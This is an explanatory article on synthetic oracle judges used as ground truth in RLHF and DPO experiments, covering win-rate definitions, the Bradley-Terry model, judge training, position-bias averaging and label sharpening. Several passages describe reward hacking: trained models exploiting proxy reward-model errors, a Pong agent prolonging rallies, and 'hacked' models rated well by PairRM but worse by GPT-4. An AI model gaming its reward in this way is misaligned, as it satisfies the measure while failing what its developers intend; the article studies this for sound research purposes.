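# Synthetic oracle judges as ground truth in preference-optimisation experiments

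## What a synthetic oracle judge is and why experiments use one

A synthetic oracle judge is a model that stands in for people in experiments on preference learning, in which developers train a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers. Given a prompt and two candidate answers, the judge outputs a preference for one, and the experimenters treat that preference as true by definition. They may use the judge to label training data, to score the finished model, or both. The experiments usually test versions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO) to learn how these methods behave and which works better.

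Experiments use a synthetic judge because they need many labels for newly generated text. When a researcher compares two training methods, the texts to judge do not exist until both models have finished training, so no existing dataset contains labels for them. Every change of a setting produces another batch to judge. A win rate near 50%, estimated from N independent yes-or-no verdicts, has a standard error of roughly 0.5/√N, so distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% at two standard errors takes about 2,500 verdicts for each pair of models. A study that compares several methods, each at several settings, has dozens of pairs.

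People can supply such verdicts, but hiring them is expensive. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF puts a typical contract for human preference data at about half a million dollars and notes that buyers throw out much of the first batches. The labels they keep are still noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and they agreed with their hired labellers on only 38% of the sentiment comparisons and 46% of the comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The noise affected their results. A summariser trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 in only 40% of cases. They also conceded that the apparent advantage of one data-collection method over another might be largely noise,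 since training runs vary a good deal and are expensive to repeat with human labellers.

Human labels can also contain systematic errors. Labellers in the same study preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Lambert points out that preferences also drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed, so a team that tests method C a year later cannot recreate the same human judge. A trained judge can be saved as a file, and anyone who has the file can run it on new text as often as they like under the same conditions.

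### Preferences and win rates as probabilities

The cleanest statement of what such an experiment measures comes from Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*. A record of preference data consists of a prompt x, two answers y₀ and y₁, and a label l, which is 1 if y₁ is the preferred answer and 0 if y₀ is. Each part comes from its own probability distribution:

$$x \sim p(x), \quad y_0 \sim p(y_0 \mid x), \quad y_1 \sim p(y_1 \mid x), \quad l \sim p(l \mid x, y_0, y_1)$$

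The experimenter chooses the prompts and the models that write the answers. The last distribution is the preference classifier, the function that gives the probability that y₁ is preferred to y₀:

$$p(l = 1 \mid x, y_0, y_1)$$

With human labellers, nobody gets to choose this function or write it down. It depends on who the labellers are and how the researchers ask them, and it becomes visible only through the individual verdicts that it produces. The prompts and the classifier together make up the preference environment in which a method trains and in which the experimenter tests it:

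$$\mathcal{E} = \big(p(x),\; p(l \mid x, y_0, y_1)\big)$$

Most methods add an assumption about the classifier's shape. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, every answer has a score r, and the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two scores, passed through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ):

$$p(l = 1 \mid x, y_0, y_1) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\big)$$

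This is a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the model implies that they prefer A to C with probability about 0.778. Real preferences may not fit this pattern, and can even be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

The usual measure of success is the win rate, the average probability that an answer y from the trained model is preferred to an answer y₀ from a fixed comparison model:

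$$\text{win rate} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim p(y_0 \mid x)} \big[\, p(l = 1 \mid x, y_0, y) \,\big]$$

Zhang and Ranganath prove that this is essentially the only measure with two modest properties. For a single prompt with two fixed answers, the measure must rise with the probability of preference, and over many prompts and answers, each comparison must count in proportion to how often it occurs. The only remaining choice is which increasing function to apply to the probability before averaging. When preferences come from people, an experimenter can only estimate the term inside the brackets, by collecting verdicts on the texts in question, but when they come from an oracle, the experimenter can compute it for any prompt and any two answers. This removes the labelling error, though some sampling error remains because the average is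 over a finite set of prompts and answers.

### The methods under test

Several of the methods limit or report how far a model has moved from its starting point, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model π and a starting model π_ref, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over answers y that π generates to prompts x. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as π puts more probability on answers that π_ref would rarely produce.

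Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred answers is the simplest method. It drops the losing answer of each pair and trains the model to make the winning answer more likely, using the same loss as for ordinary text.

RLHF has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores a single answer, so that the Bradley-Terry formula applied to its scores reproduces the labels as well as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model to maximise the expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. A larger β keeps the language model closer to the starting model.

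DPO reaches for the same goal without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observed that at the optimum of the RLHF objective the score of an answer equals β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. One can therefore train the language model directly on the labelled pairs, by minimising

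$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one.

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model. It draws n answers to each prompt and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The resulting distribution's KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. The drawback is that every answer requires n generations.

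### Putting the oracle in the labellers' place

In an experiment with an oracle judge, the experimenter supplies the preference classifier. Zhang and Ranganath, for example, trained one judge for each of two public datasets of prompts and answers, OpenAssistant and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. They then replaced the human labels with the judge's labels for the same pairs, a step known as relabelling. They trained models on the new labels with SFT, RLHF and DPO, and used the same judge to compute each model's win rate over the model it had started from, always on the same 100 test prompts.

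The method under test normally sees only the oracle's labels. If it could query the oracle's probabilities during training, the experiment would no longer resemble learning from a batch of human comparisons. Experimenters sometimes lift this restriction on purpose, and being able to do so is one of the better reasons to use an oracle. Rafailov and colleagues ran one version of PPO with direct access to the true reward, alongside the ordinary version that learned its reward model from labels. Comparing the two distinguishes a poor reward model from a poor search for high reward, faults that otherwise look alike. This comparison isn't possible when people are the source of truth, because there is no true reward function to give the method.

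Such experiments involve three models that are easy to confuse, partly because researchers call two of them "reward models".

- The oracle defines the truth. It stays fixed throughout.
- The proxy is whatever the method learns from the oracle's labels in order to predict further preferences. In RLHF it is the reward model.
- The model in training (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes the answers, and the method adjusts it to do well by the proxy.

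The judge, the reward model and the model in training may all start from the same base model. In the study by Zhang and Ranganath, this is Pythia-2.8b, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The reward model, which serves as the proxy, still differs from the oracle. Their reward models reached an accuracy of 82.8% on the oracle's labels for OpenAssistant and 81.4% for the Anthropic data, so they ranked between a sixth and a fifth of the pairs incorrectly. A language model trained hard to raise its proxy score can end up exploiting those mistakes, and an oracle lets the experimenter track both scores at once. The distinction between proxy and language model is slightly less clear in DPO, where the language model defines its own implicit proxy, β log(π/π_ref), while SFT on preferred answers has no proxy.

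### Judges that nobody declares correct

Developers also use AI judges for a different purpose, to build or assess a product. A company that wants a safer assistant but has few human labels may have a language model compare answers using a written list of principles, then train the assistant on the verdicts. If that judge is biased towards long answers, the bias is an error that will make the assistant worse, whereas in an oracle experiment it would be part of the definition of a good answer.

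The DPO paper contains both uses. For summaries and dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues computed win rates with GPT-4, a commercial language model. Because they used its judgements as estimates of people's, they had to check them against human judgements. With their first prompt, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so they switched to a prompt that made concision a criterion too. GPT-4's choices then matched people's in 67% of comparisons between DPO and PPO summaries, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

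For a third task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, they used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They needed no such check because they defined a positive continuation as one to which the classifier gave a high probability. Yet they chose a larger classifier than the default because they found the default's rewards "somewhat inaccurate". Strictly speaking, a reward that is true by definition cannot be inaccurate. They evidently wanted the definition to resemble what readers mean by a positive review, and nearly all researchers who use oracle judges want a similar resemblance.

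### From game scores to trained judges

Researchers simulated preference labels before there were language models that could use them. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli tested their method on "synthetic" feedback drawn from their own statistical model of preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues cited that work in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which made the technique familiar. They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing the agents the score. In some runs, a human contractor periodically watched two clips of one or two seconds and picked the better one. In parallel runs, a "synthetic oracle" immediately picked the clip that had earned more reward in the underlying task.

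This let Christiano and colleagues measure the effect of human error. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, and on most of the Atari games they did about as well as oracle labels or slightly worse. On one task human labels did better, because contractors had instructions to prefer a four-legged robot that was standing upright, and this turned out to be a more useful hint than the official reward. The human results come from a single run per task, while the oracle curves average three to five. The researchers also used oracle labels throughout when they removed parts of their algorithm one by one to see which mattered. In one of these tests, the agent learned its reward model only from comparisons collected at the start of training. In Pong it sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, and kept up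 the same rally indefinitely.

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to text. Text has no game score, so they trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews and defined a passage's reward as the classifier's log-odds that it was positive. A simulated labeller always chose the continuation with the highest reward. Training a model on 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as giving it direct access to the reward. Because they knew the reward, they could also estimate the best result any model could achieve at a given KL divergence, which they could not have done from any number of human labels. Their model fell well short of that result after the usual amount of training and closed most of the gap with more.

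In 77% of contexts, human labellers preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to those from a model trained on the classifier's reward. The classifier was a good ground truth for studying the algorithm, but a poor substitute for labellers who had been told to reward "positive and happy" text.

The sentiment experiment in the DPO paper follows directly from this earlier work, and its size shows what is possible when people don't have to label the data. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews and labelled all six pairs, which makes 150,000 comparisons. They trained 22 models and measured true reward and KL divergence after every 100 steps of each run. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward, so errors in a learned reward model cannot fully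 explain why PPO did worse. It is unclear how far a result about positive film reviews carries over to a general assistant.

By then the oracle had changed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used as their "gold" standard a large reward model of the kind that developers train on human comparisons. AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulator of human feedback, replaced human annotators with prompted language models. Zhang and Ranganath's judges differ even more from a game score, because they read both answers together and their preferences need not follow from any score. These oracles can judge answers to open-ended requests, which a sentiment classifier cannot. However, the score in the Atari game Pong is the object of the game, whereas a judge fitted to human comparisons is another imperfect model of the people who made them, and its quality depends on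 how the experimenters chose and trained it.

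## Choosing and training the judge

An experimenter can train an oracle judge or use one that someone else has released. The form of the judge's output matters because each form builds in assumptions about what preferences are like, and those assumptions become part of the experiment's ground truth. Four forms are in common use.

| Kind of oracle | Input | Output | Built-in assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
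| Pairwise classifier | The prompt and both answers | The probability that one answer is better | Very little about how preferences fit together, though the order of the answers can affect the result |
| Gold reward model | The prompt and one answer | A score | Every answer has a fixed worth, whatever it competes against |
| Prompted general-purpose model | Instructions, the prompt and both answers | A written choice | The model's existing standards, steered by the instructions, are close enough to people's |
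| Generative reward model | The prompt and both answers | A written verdict, sometimes after written reasoning | The same as for a pairwise classifier, but the output may be a bare choice with no probability |

The boundaries between types of judge aren't sharp. The same network can serve as a pairwise classifier if the experimenter uses the probability of each possible verdict, or as a generative reward model if the experimenter uses only the verdict.

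### Training a pairwise classifier

Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small language model, to judge which of two responses is better. Their template gives the question, candidate response A and candidate response B, then ends with "The better answer is Candidate Response", and the model predicts the next letter. They used the standard language-modelling loss on that letter alone, so if response A was preferred, the loss was the negative log of the probability the model gave to "A". After training, the probability of the letter that stands for y₁ is the classifier's estimate of p(l = 1 | x, y₀, y₁).

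Each pair of answers went into the training set twice, once in each order. "A" is therefore the correct letter in exactly half of the examples, and the judge cannot lower its loss by favouring one position. It can still give different probabilities for the two orders of a pair, so Zhang and Ranganath average the two probabilities whenever they use the judge. They then sharpen the result.

They used the RMSProp optimiser with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, batches of 64 examples, and a limit of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), including the final letter. This limit is tight, at fewer than 400 English words for the question and both answers together. Doubling it left the accuracy unchanged, so they kept the shorter limit for efficiency. This suggests that the shorter limit is enough for the answers in the dataset, but the trained models may write longer answers that don't fit.

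On held-out data, the judge picked the letter matching the human label in 68.8% of cases, against 50% for guessing. The appendix does not specify whether this figure is for the OpenAssistant judge or the Anthropic one. The accuracy is less poor than it looks, because people also disagree with each other about many such pairs. Still, relabelling with this judge changes the data substantially, since it contradicts the human label on almost a third of new pairs.

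Researchers can also download a classifier of this kind. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, asked which pairs of answers are most worth paying people to label. They used a model called PairRM instead of human labellers, for the usual reasons of cost and consistency. They call PairRM a "gold RM", but it takes both answers together, so it is a classifier. LLM-Blender, the project that released PairRM, gives a limit of 412 tokens for each answer. Text beyond that limit has no effect on which answer is labelled better.

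### What a score imposes

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar problem, how to choose informative pairs so that a model learns from fewer comparisons, but used a gold reward model. The team added a linear layer to Gemini Pro, a Google language model, to turn the network's final internal representation of a prompt and answer into one number. They trained the layer and the network together on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was 0.755 for helpfulness and 0.748 for harmlessness, which they note is higher than that of the largest models in Anthropic's 2022 paper. It is also six or seven points above the Pythia judge's. The larger network may explain this, but if the Pythia figure describes OpenAssistant, the two results come from different data and are hard to compare.

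A score makes the oracle's preferences simple to describe, and it also forces them into a pattern. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two scores, and differences add up along a chain:

$$r(A) - r(C) = \big(r(A) - r(B)\big) + \big(r(B) - r(C)\big)$$

The odds therefore multiply, which explains the earlier example of 0.6 and 0.7 leading to 0.778. The two preferences are odds of 1.5 and about 2.33, so the odds for A over C have to be 3.5, a probability of 3.5/4.5. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) gives the general formula:

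$$p_{AC} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1 - p_{AB})(1 - p_{BC})}{p_{AB}\; p_{BC}}}$$

Nothing about A and C themselves can change this number, whereas a pairwise classifier could return 0.6, 0.9 or even 0.4 for the same pair.

The formula is very sensitive when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The same paper compares two preference models that both give a probability of 0.02 for B over C, but give 0.9999 and 0.9801 for A over B. Those two values differ by less than 0.02, yet the first model implies that A beats C with probability 0.995, and the second implies 0.501. A proxy can therefore closely fit the labels of an oracle with extreme preference probabilities and still be badly wrong about a pair that was never in the data.

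Scores also make the idea of a best model simpler than it might be in reality. If one answer has a higher score than another, it has a better chance against every opponent. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, as a result, the model with the highest win rate against one comparison model also has the highest win rate against all others. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, the best model can depend on the opponent, and a model with a good win rate against the starting model may not have one against other opponents.

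RLHF and DPO, in their usual forms, both assume the Bradley-Terry model, and an oracle with scores satisfies that assumption exactly. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator draws its labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the method under test fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to them. The method can fail for lack of data or capacity, but never because preferences don't follow from scores. If human preferences don't follow from scores, an experiment like this cannot measure how much that harms the method.

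A classifier that takes both answers together can show whether the oracle's preferences depart from what a reward model can represent with one score per answer. Besides their reward model, Zhang and Ranganath trained a second pairwise judge on the oracle's labels. It was less accurate than the reward model on OpenAssistant (80.5% against 82.8%) but more accurate on the Anthropic data (85.2% against 81.4%). They attribute this to the original data, since OpenAssistant ranks all the answers to a prompt on one scale and Anthropic's dataset does not. This is plausible but not established, because a ranking guarantees a consistent order but not that preference odds multiply across pairs, and both models learned from the oracle's labels rather than the rankings.

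Some scoring models don't learn from comparisons. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with several related methods, using an existing model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, as the judge. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), a linear layer on top of the language model outputs scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a weighted sum of these five gives the overall score. NVIDIA trained the model on 10,000 human-annotated examples and found that this approach separates helpfulness from length better than training on pairwise rankings. The drawback for an oracle experiment is that a one-point gap between two overall scores has no fixed meaning as a probability, so an experimenter who wants probabilities has to add a rule for producing them.

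When NVIDIA released this model, it had the highest accuracy on RewardBench, at 92.0% overall. RewardBench is a public test in which a model must identify the better of two answers. The model scored only 67.4% on a companion set of older preference data, which NVIDIA thinks is probably because its training did not include data from those sources. An oracle's accuracy depends heavily on whose labels it is tested against, so an oracle with 92% accuracy is not necessarily a better model of people in general than one with 69%.

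Sun and colleagues argue that any reasonable reward model would have served equally well, since the experiment assumes that its scores are true. This is logically right, because they were asking which algorithm best optimises a given judge. But different judges might rank the algorithms differently, and they did pick a judge from near the top of the leaderboard.

### Prompted models and written verdicts

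The quickest way to get an oracle is to prompt a general-purpose language model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) does this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The prompts and answers come from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four models' answers to each prompt. For every possible pair of answers to the same prompt, the experiment asks DeepSeek to choose the better one, with the two answers in random order and no worked examples. This produced 89,625 labelled pairs for 15,053 prompts. The method under test generates new pairs as it runs, and these need labels too, so keeping UltraFeedback's existing labels would have mixed two definitions of a good answer.

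This kind of oracle needs no training data, but nobody has fitted it to any particular group of people. Its standards come from its developer's training and from the wording of the instructions. The experimenter can only test candidates and pick one, and such tests are often small. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) chose a judge for its evaluations by trying GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 on 120 pairs with known labels, taking the majority of three verdicts for each pair. It rejected GPT-5.5 because it got only 50% of the mathematics pairs right, against 70% for GLM-5.1. There were 20 mathematics pairs, so the gap was four pairs, and GPT-5.5 led by the same margin on a dataset about truthfulness. Over all 120 pairs, each model matched 82 labels. A test of this size cannot tell two decent judges apart, although it can identify a very poor one.

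Using several judges makes a study less dependent on any one choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of which pairs to label for DPO, uses three reward models, including a deliberately weak one and a strong one, and three sizes of GPT-5. The GPT-5 models are instructed to answer only 0 or 1 to name the winner. If the provider withdraws a commercial model like these, nobody can repeat the experiment with the same ground truth, and repeatability was one of the main reasons to use an oracle.

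A generative reward model also writes its verdict, but experimenters train it on preference data. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) built one for creative writing from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Their data came from LitBench, which pairs stories that Reddit users wrote for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as better. They trained on 21,000 pairs, each presented in both orders, for a total of 42,000 examples, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They then froze the model and used it as the gold evaluator for the rest of the study. It outputs a short verdict without reasoning, which limits the compute needed for evaluation.

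The gold evaluator agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. Raychev and colleagues note that votes are only an implicit preference, since nobody asked readers to compare the two stories. When only prompted, an off-the-shelf Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold evaluator on 60.0% of pairs. After training on the evaluator's labels, it agreed on 83.2%. This suggests that two models from one family can judge stories quite differently if only one has been trained to do so.

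### Why the oracle is usually larger than the learner

In most of these studies the oracle is much larger than the models that learn from it.

| Study | Oracle | Language model under test |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ranganath | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | Pythia, 2.8 billion |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Pro | Gemini Nano, a far smaller model |
| Sun and colleagues | Nemotron-4, 340 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion and 70 billion |
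| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3, 32 billion | Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion |
| Yang and colleagues | PairRM, 0.4 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |

Dwaracherla and colleagues paired a large oracle with a small proxy reward model because people may behave in more complex ways than a reward model can represent. If the proxy could match the oracle perfectly, it would make no mistakes for the language model to exploit, and the experiment would leave out the problem that makes learning from people difficult. They widened the gap between the two models further by freezing the proxy's Gemini Nano network and training only a small add-on with two hidden layers of 128 units each.

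Some evidence suggests that a larger oracle leaves the learner more to discover. Raychev and colleagues kept the language model at 4 billion parameters and varied the size of the proxy that trained it. Among proxies that give their verdict directly, moving from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the language model's rating under the gold evaluator from 1467 to 1630, on a scale like the one used for chess players. The gains from larger proxies had not levelled off even at three times the size of the language model.

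Parameter count is only a rough guide to complexity, though. A tiny proxy could easily imitate a very large judge that mostly rewarded length. The rule also has exceptions. PairRM, which LLM-Blender describes as an extremely small model, has a twentieth of the parameters of the Llama model that it judged. The worry is that the larger model will learn to produce answers that PairRM prefers for qualities no person would value. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 evaluate the same answers, and agreed to treat a model as "hacked" if its results improved under PairRM but got worse under GPT-4. They add that PairRM's verdicts would still count as correct within the experiment.

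### When the oracle and the learner share a base model

Zhang and Ranganath's judge, proxies and language models all start from Pythia, which probably makes the oracle easier to learn from than people are. Pythia matched human labels 68.8% of the time, while the proxies matched the judge's labels between 80% and 85% of the time. Part of the improvement must come from replacing many inconsistent labellers with one fixed function. Part may come from the proxy inheriting the judge's internal representations, which would make it easy to learn whatever the judge relies on. These figures don't show how much each contributes. Either way, a method that depends on a learned reward model gets a better one here than it might get from real labellers.

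A judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Researchers who use language models as judges often guard against this. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) keeps the models that generate its data separate from those that judge it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), which investigates whether judges prefer their own output, takes its reference labels from a majority vote of three models unrelated to the ones it tests. Every competitor in Zhang and Ranganath's experiment is a Pythia model, so a general bias towards Pythia's style would not favour one model family over another. But it could favour a training method that keeps the language model close to its starting point over one that moves it further away.

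Raychev and colleagues discuss this problem in their own results. In seven of eight settings, their gold evaluator rated language models trained with immediate-verdict proxies above those trained with proxies that reason first. But the gold evaluator also gives its verdict immediately, and all the models belong to the Qwen3 family. They suggest that on unfamiliar text the trained judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from. If so, part of the apparent advantage would reflect agreement between related models. A different and much larger Qwen3 model favoured the immediate-verdict side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to settle the question, and this model is also from the same family. They propose, but have not run, a better test that compares the gold evaluator with the untrained model it started from, on human stories and on text from early and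 late in training.

The judge and the learner can also be connected indirectly. Sun and colleagues used a Nemotron reward model to judge Llama models, but they had first fine-tuned the Llama models on 100,000 responses from Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, which NVIDIA had trained partly with the same reward model. The Llama models therefore began by imitating a model already trained in part to score well with the judge.

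### The judge's training data and the pairs it relabels

The choice of training data determines whose preferences count as ground truth. Reddit users' votes on stories and Anthropic labellers' judgements of harmlessness are different standards, and a method that does well under one may do less well under the other. The data also limits where the oracle's verdicts are likely to make sense. Raychev and colleagues' evaluator was trained on human-written stories, and its 79% agreement applies to such stories. In one of their settings, 94% of the stories from a highly rated model began with the same line. The evaluator compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so it could not penalise repetition across prompts, and its training data would hardly have contained anything like it.

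Memorisation is a risk when the judge relabels pairs that it was trained on. Zhang and Ranganath trained their judge on the same pairwise training set that they used for the SFT models, then relabelled the data for the methods under test. If the judge had memorised some of its training pairs, it would return the original human labels for those pairs, mistakes included, while on new pairs it would follow whatever general rule it had learned. The methods would then train on one kind of preference, and the experimenters would measure their win rates on another. Every method would look somewhat worse than it is, and a method that fits its training labels very closely might be affected most.

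How much the judge memorised is unknown. The experimenters could find out by comparing its accuracy on its training pairs with the 68.8% on held-out pairs. A small gap would mean that the overlap hardly matters, while 95% accuracy on the training pairs would mean that most of the supposedly new labels are the old human ones.

Raychev and colleagues trained the gold evaluator on one block of LitBench and appear to have avoided the problem by relabelling a separate block for the proxies. They report that the number of relabelled pairs is consistent with the pairs having come from the unused part of the dataset, but they no longer have the full record of how they produced them. They used the same 1,000 pairs to validate both the evaluator and the proxies. The evaluator had not trained on these pairs, so it could not have memorised them, but anything unusual about them would affect both measurements.

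Generating new answers is a simpler solution. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew prompts from the training split of Anthropic's helpfulness data, which their oracle had probably been trained on, but they used Gemini Nano to generate the answers, so the oracle could not have memorised human labels for them. Sun and colleagues also sampled new answers from their own models. Yang and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, which LLM-Blender lists among PairRM's training datasets, but PairRM labelled new answers generated by their Llama model.

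Overlap between the judge's training data and the experiment's data is harder to rule out when the judge is a prompted general-purpose model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* uses DeepSeek to judge the original answers in UltraFeedback, which has been public for years. DeepSeek's training data may include those answers with their old labels, and an experimenter who did not train the model has no list of training pairs to check.

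## Turning the judge's outputs into preference labels

A pairwise judge outputs the probability of a letter, while a training method needs records that name a winner. To convert one into the other, an experimenter must account for the order of the answers and decide how confident the oracle should be and whether chance or deliberate mistakes should affect the labels. Papers usually describe these choices in an appendix or a footnote, but the choices can change which model has the higher win rate and which training method looks better.

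### Averaging over both orders

Let f(a, b) be the probability that Zhang and Ranganath's judge outputs "A" when answer a comes first and b second. Averaged over both orders, its preference for y₁ is

$$\hat{p}(l = 1 \mid x, y_0, y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\, f(y_1, y_0) + \big(1 - f(y_0, y_1)\big) \big]$$

Suppose the judge would favour y₁ with probability 0.60 if position had no effect, but adds 0.15 to whichever answer comes first. With y₁ first, it outputs "A" with probability 0.75. With y₀ first, it outputs "A" with probability 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for y₁. Averaging 0.75 and 0.45 removes the bias and gives 0.60. An experimenter who forgot to convert the second output and averaged the two probabilities of "A" would get 0.65, which is 0.5 plus the bias and would be the same for any two answers.

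Averaging also makes the probabilities for y₁ over y₀ and y₀ over y₁ add up to 1, so a model always has a 50% win rate against itself. If the experimenter always put the trained model's answer first, the judge in this example would give the model a 65% win rate against an identical copy.

Averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders cancels position bias exactly only if the bias shifts the probability by the same amount in each order. If the bias acts on the log-odds instead, some distortion remains. With a true preference of 0.90 and a bias of 1 in log-odds, the two orders give 0.96 and 0.77, and their mean is 0.86. This mean still favours the right answer, and averaging the log-odds would recover 0.90. Neither kind of average removes a bias towards longer answers, because that bias favours the same answer in both orders.

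Running the judge once with the answers in random order takes less compute, and the experiment that used DeepSeek as its oracle did this. This is fair on average, but it turns the bias into noise. In the example above, a judge that returned only its verdict would pick y₁ in one order and y₀ in the other, so a 60:40 pair would have a 50:50 chance of either label. Gold reward models don't have this problem, since they score each answer separately.

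### Sharpening

Zhang and Ranganath then divide the log-odds of the averaged probability by a temperature T:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(p)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

They use T = 0.2, which multiplies the log-odds by five and so raises the odds to the fifth power.

| Judge's probability | Odds | Odds after sharpening | Sharpened probability |
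|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | 1.22 | 2.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.60 | 1.50 | 7.59 | 0.88 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 69.2 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 4.00 | 1,024 | 0.999 |

Their stated reason is "to simulate more opinionated preferences". In the table, a slight lean becomes a clear preference, and a moderate preference becomes near certainty.

The judge's training loss is lowest when its probability for an answer equals the share of labellers who would choose that answer, so an output of 0.60 is a rough estimate that 60 people in 100 would choose it. Sharpening raises that output to 0.88, which no longer estimates this share. The sharpened value is closer to the probability that a majority of a panel would favour the answer. If 60% of people favour an answer, a majority of a random panel of 35 will favour it about 89% of the time.

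Sharpening never changes which answer the oracle favours, but it can change which of two models has the higher win rate. Suppose model A's answer beats the comparison model's with probability 0.60 on every prompt. Model B wins with probability 0.95 on half of the prompts and 0.30 on the other half. Before sharpening, B leads by 62.5% to 60%. After sharpening at T = 0.2, A has a win rate of 88% and B has 51%. Zhang and Ranganath's theorem permits either measure, but the sharpened win rate mostly counts how many prompts a model wins, while the original gives more weight to the margin.

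Sharpening also makes the effects of training look larger. For example, a starting model might give a good answer and a bad answer equally often, and the oracle might prefer the good one with probability 0.60. If SFT on the preferred answers works perfectly, the trained model gives the good answer 55% of the time and has a 50.5% win rate over the starting model. If the preference is sharpened to 0.88, these figures rise to 69% and 57%. The win rate rises because sharpening puts more good answers in the training data and also makes the oracle more likely to prefer a good answer over a bad one in the evaluation.

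The order of averaging and sharpening also matters. In the earlier example, averaging 0.75 and 0.45 and then sharpening gives 0.88. Sharpening first gives 0.996 and 0.27, which average to 0.63. Averaging first cancels the position bias before sharpening can magnify it.

### Hard labels and sampled labels

As the temperature approaches zero, sharpening moves every probability except 0.5 to 0 or 1. This produces a hard label, which always marks the answer the oracle favours as the winner, however slight the preference. For a sampled label, the experimenter draws the winner at random using the oracle's probability, so if the oracle gives y₁ a probability of 0.60, y₁ wins 60% of the time.

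Gao and colleagues used hard labels for all 100,000 of their synthetic comparisons after finding that sampled labels gave noisier results. This is unsurprising, because a sampled label is weak evidence about a close pair. If the oracle gives one answer a 0.55 probability of being preferred, it takes about 270 sampled labels for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching that answer, whereas a single hard label always matches it.

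Hard labels lose information about the strength of a preference. If three answers have gold scores of 0, 0.1 and 5, raising the middle score to 4.9 leaves every hard label the same. With labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, the same change raises the middle answer's chance of beating the lowest from 52.5% to 99.3%, so enough labels would reveal the difference.

Hard labels also make the proxy overconfident. A preference of 0.51 gets the same kind of label as one of 0.99, so the proxy can often reduce its loss by inflating all its score differences. Gao and colleagues describe the labels as miscalibrated for this reason. After their experiments, they rescaled each proxy's log-odds to fit a validation set of soft labels, which record the gold model's probabilities instead of a winner. Multiplying every score difference by the same factor corrects the proxy's overall confidence, but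 not the relative sizes of the differences. It also leaves best-of-n sampling unchanged, because the highest-scoring answer stays the same.

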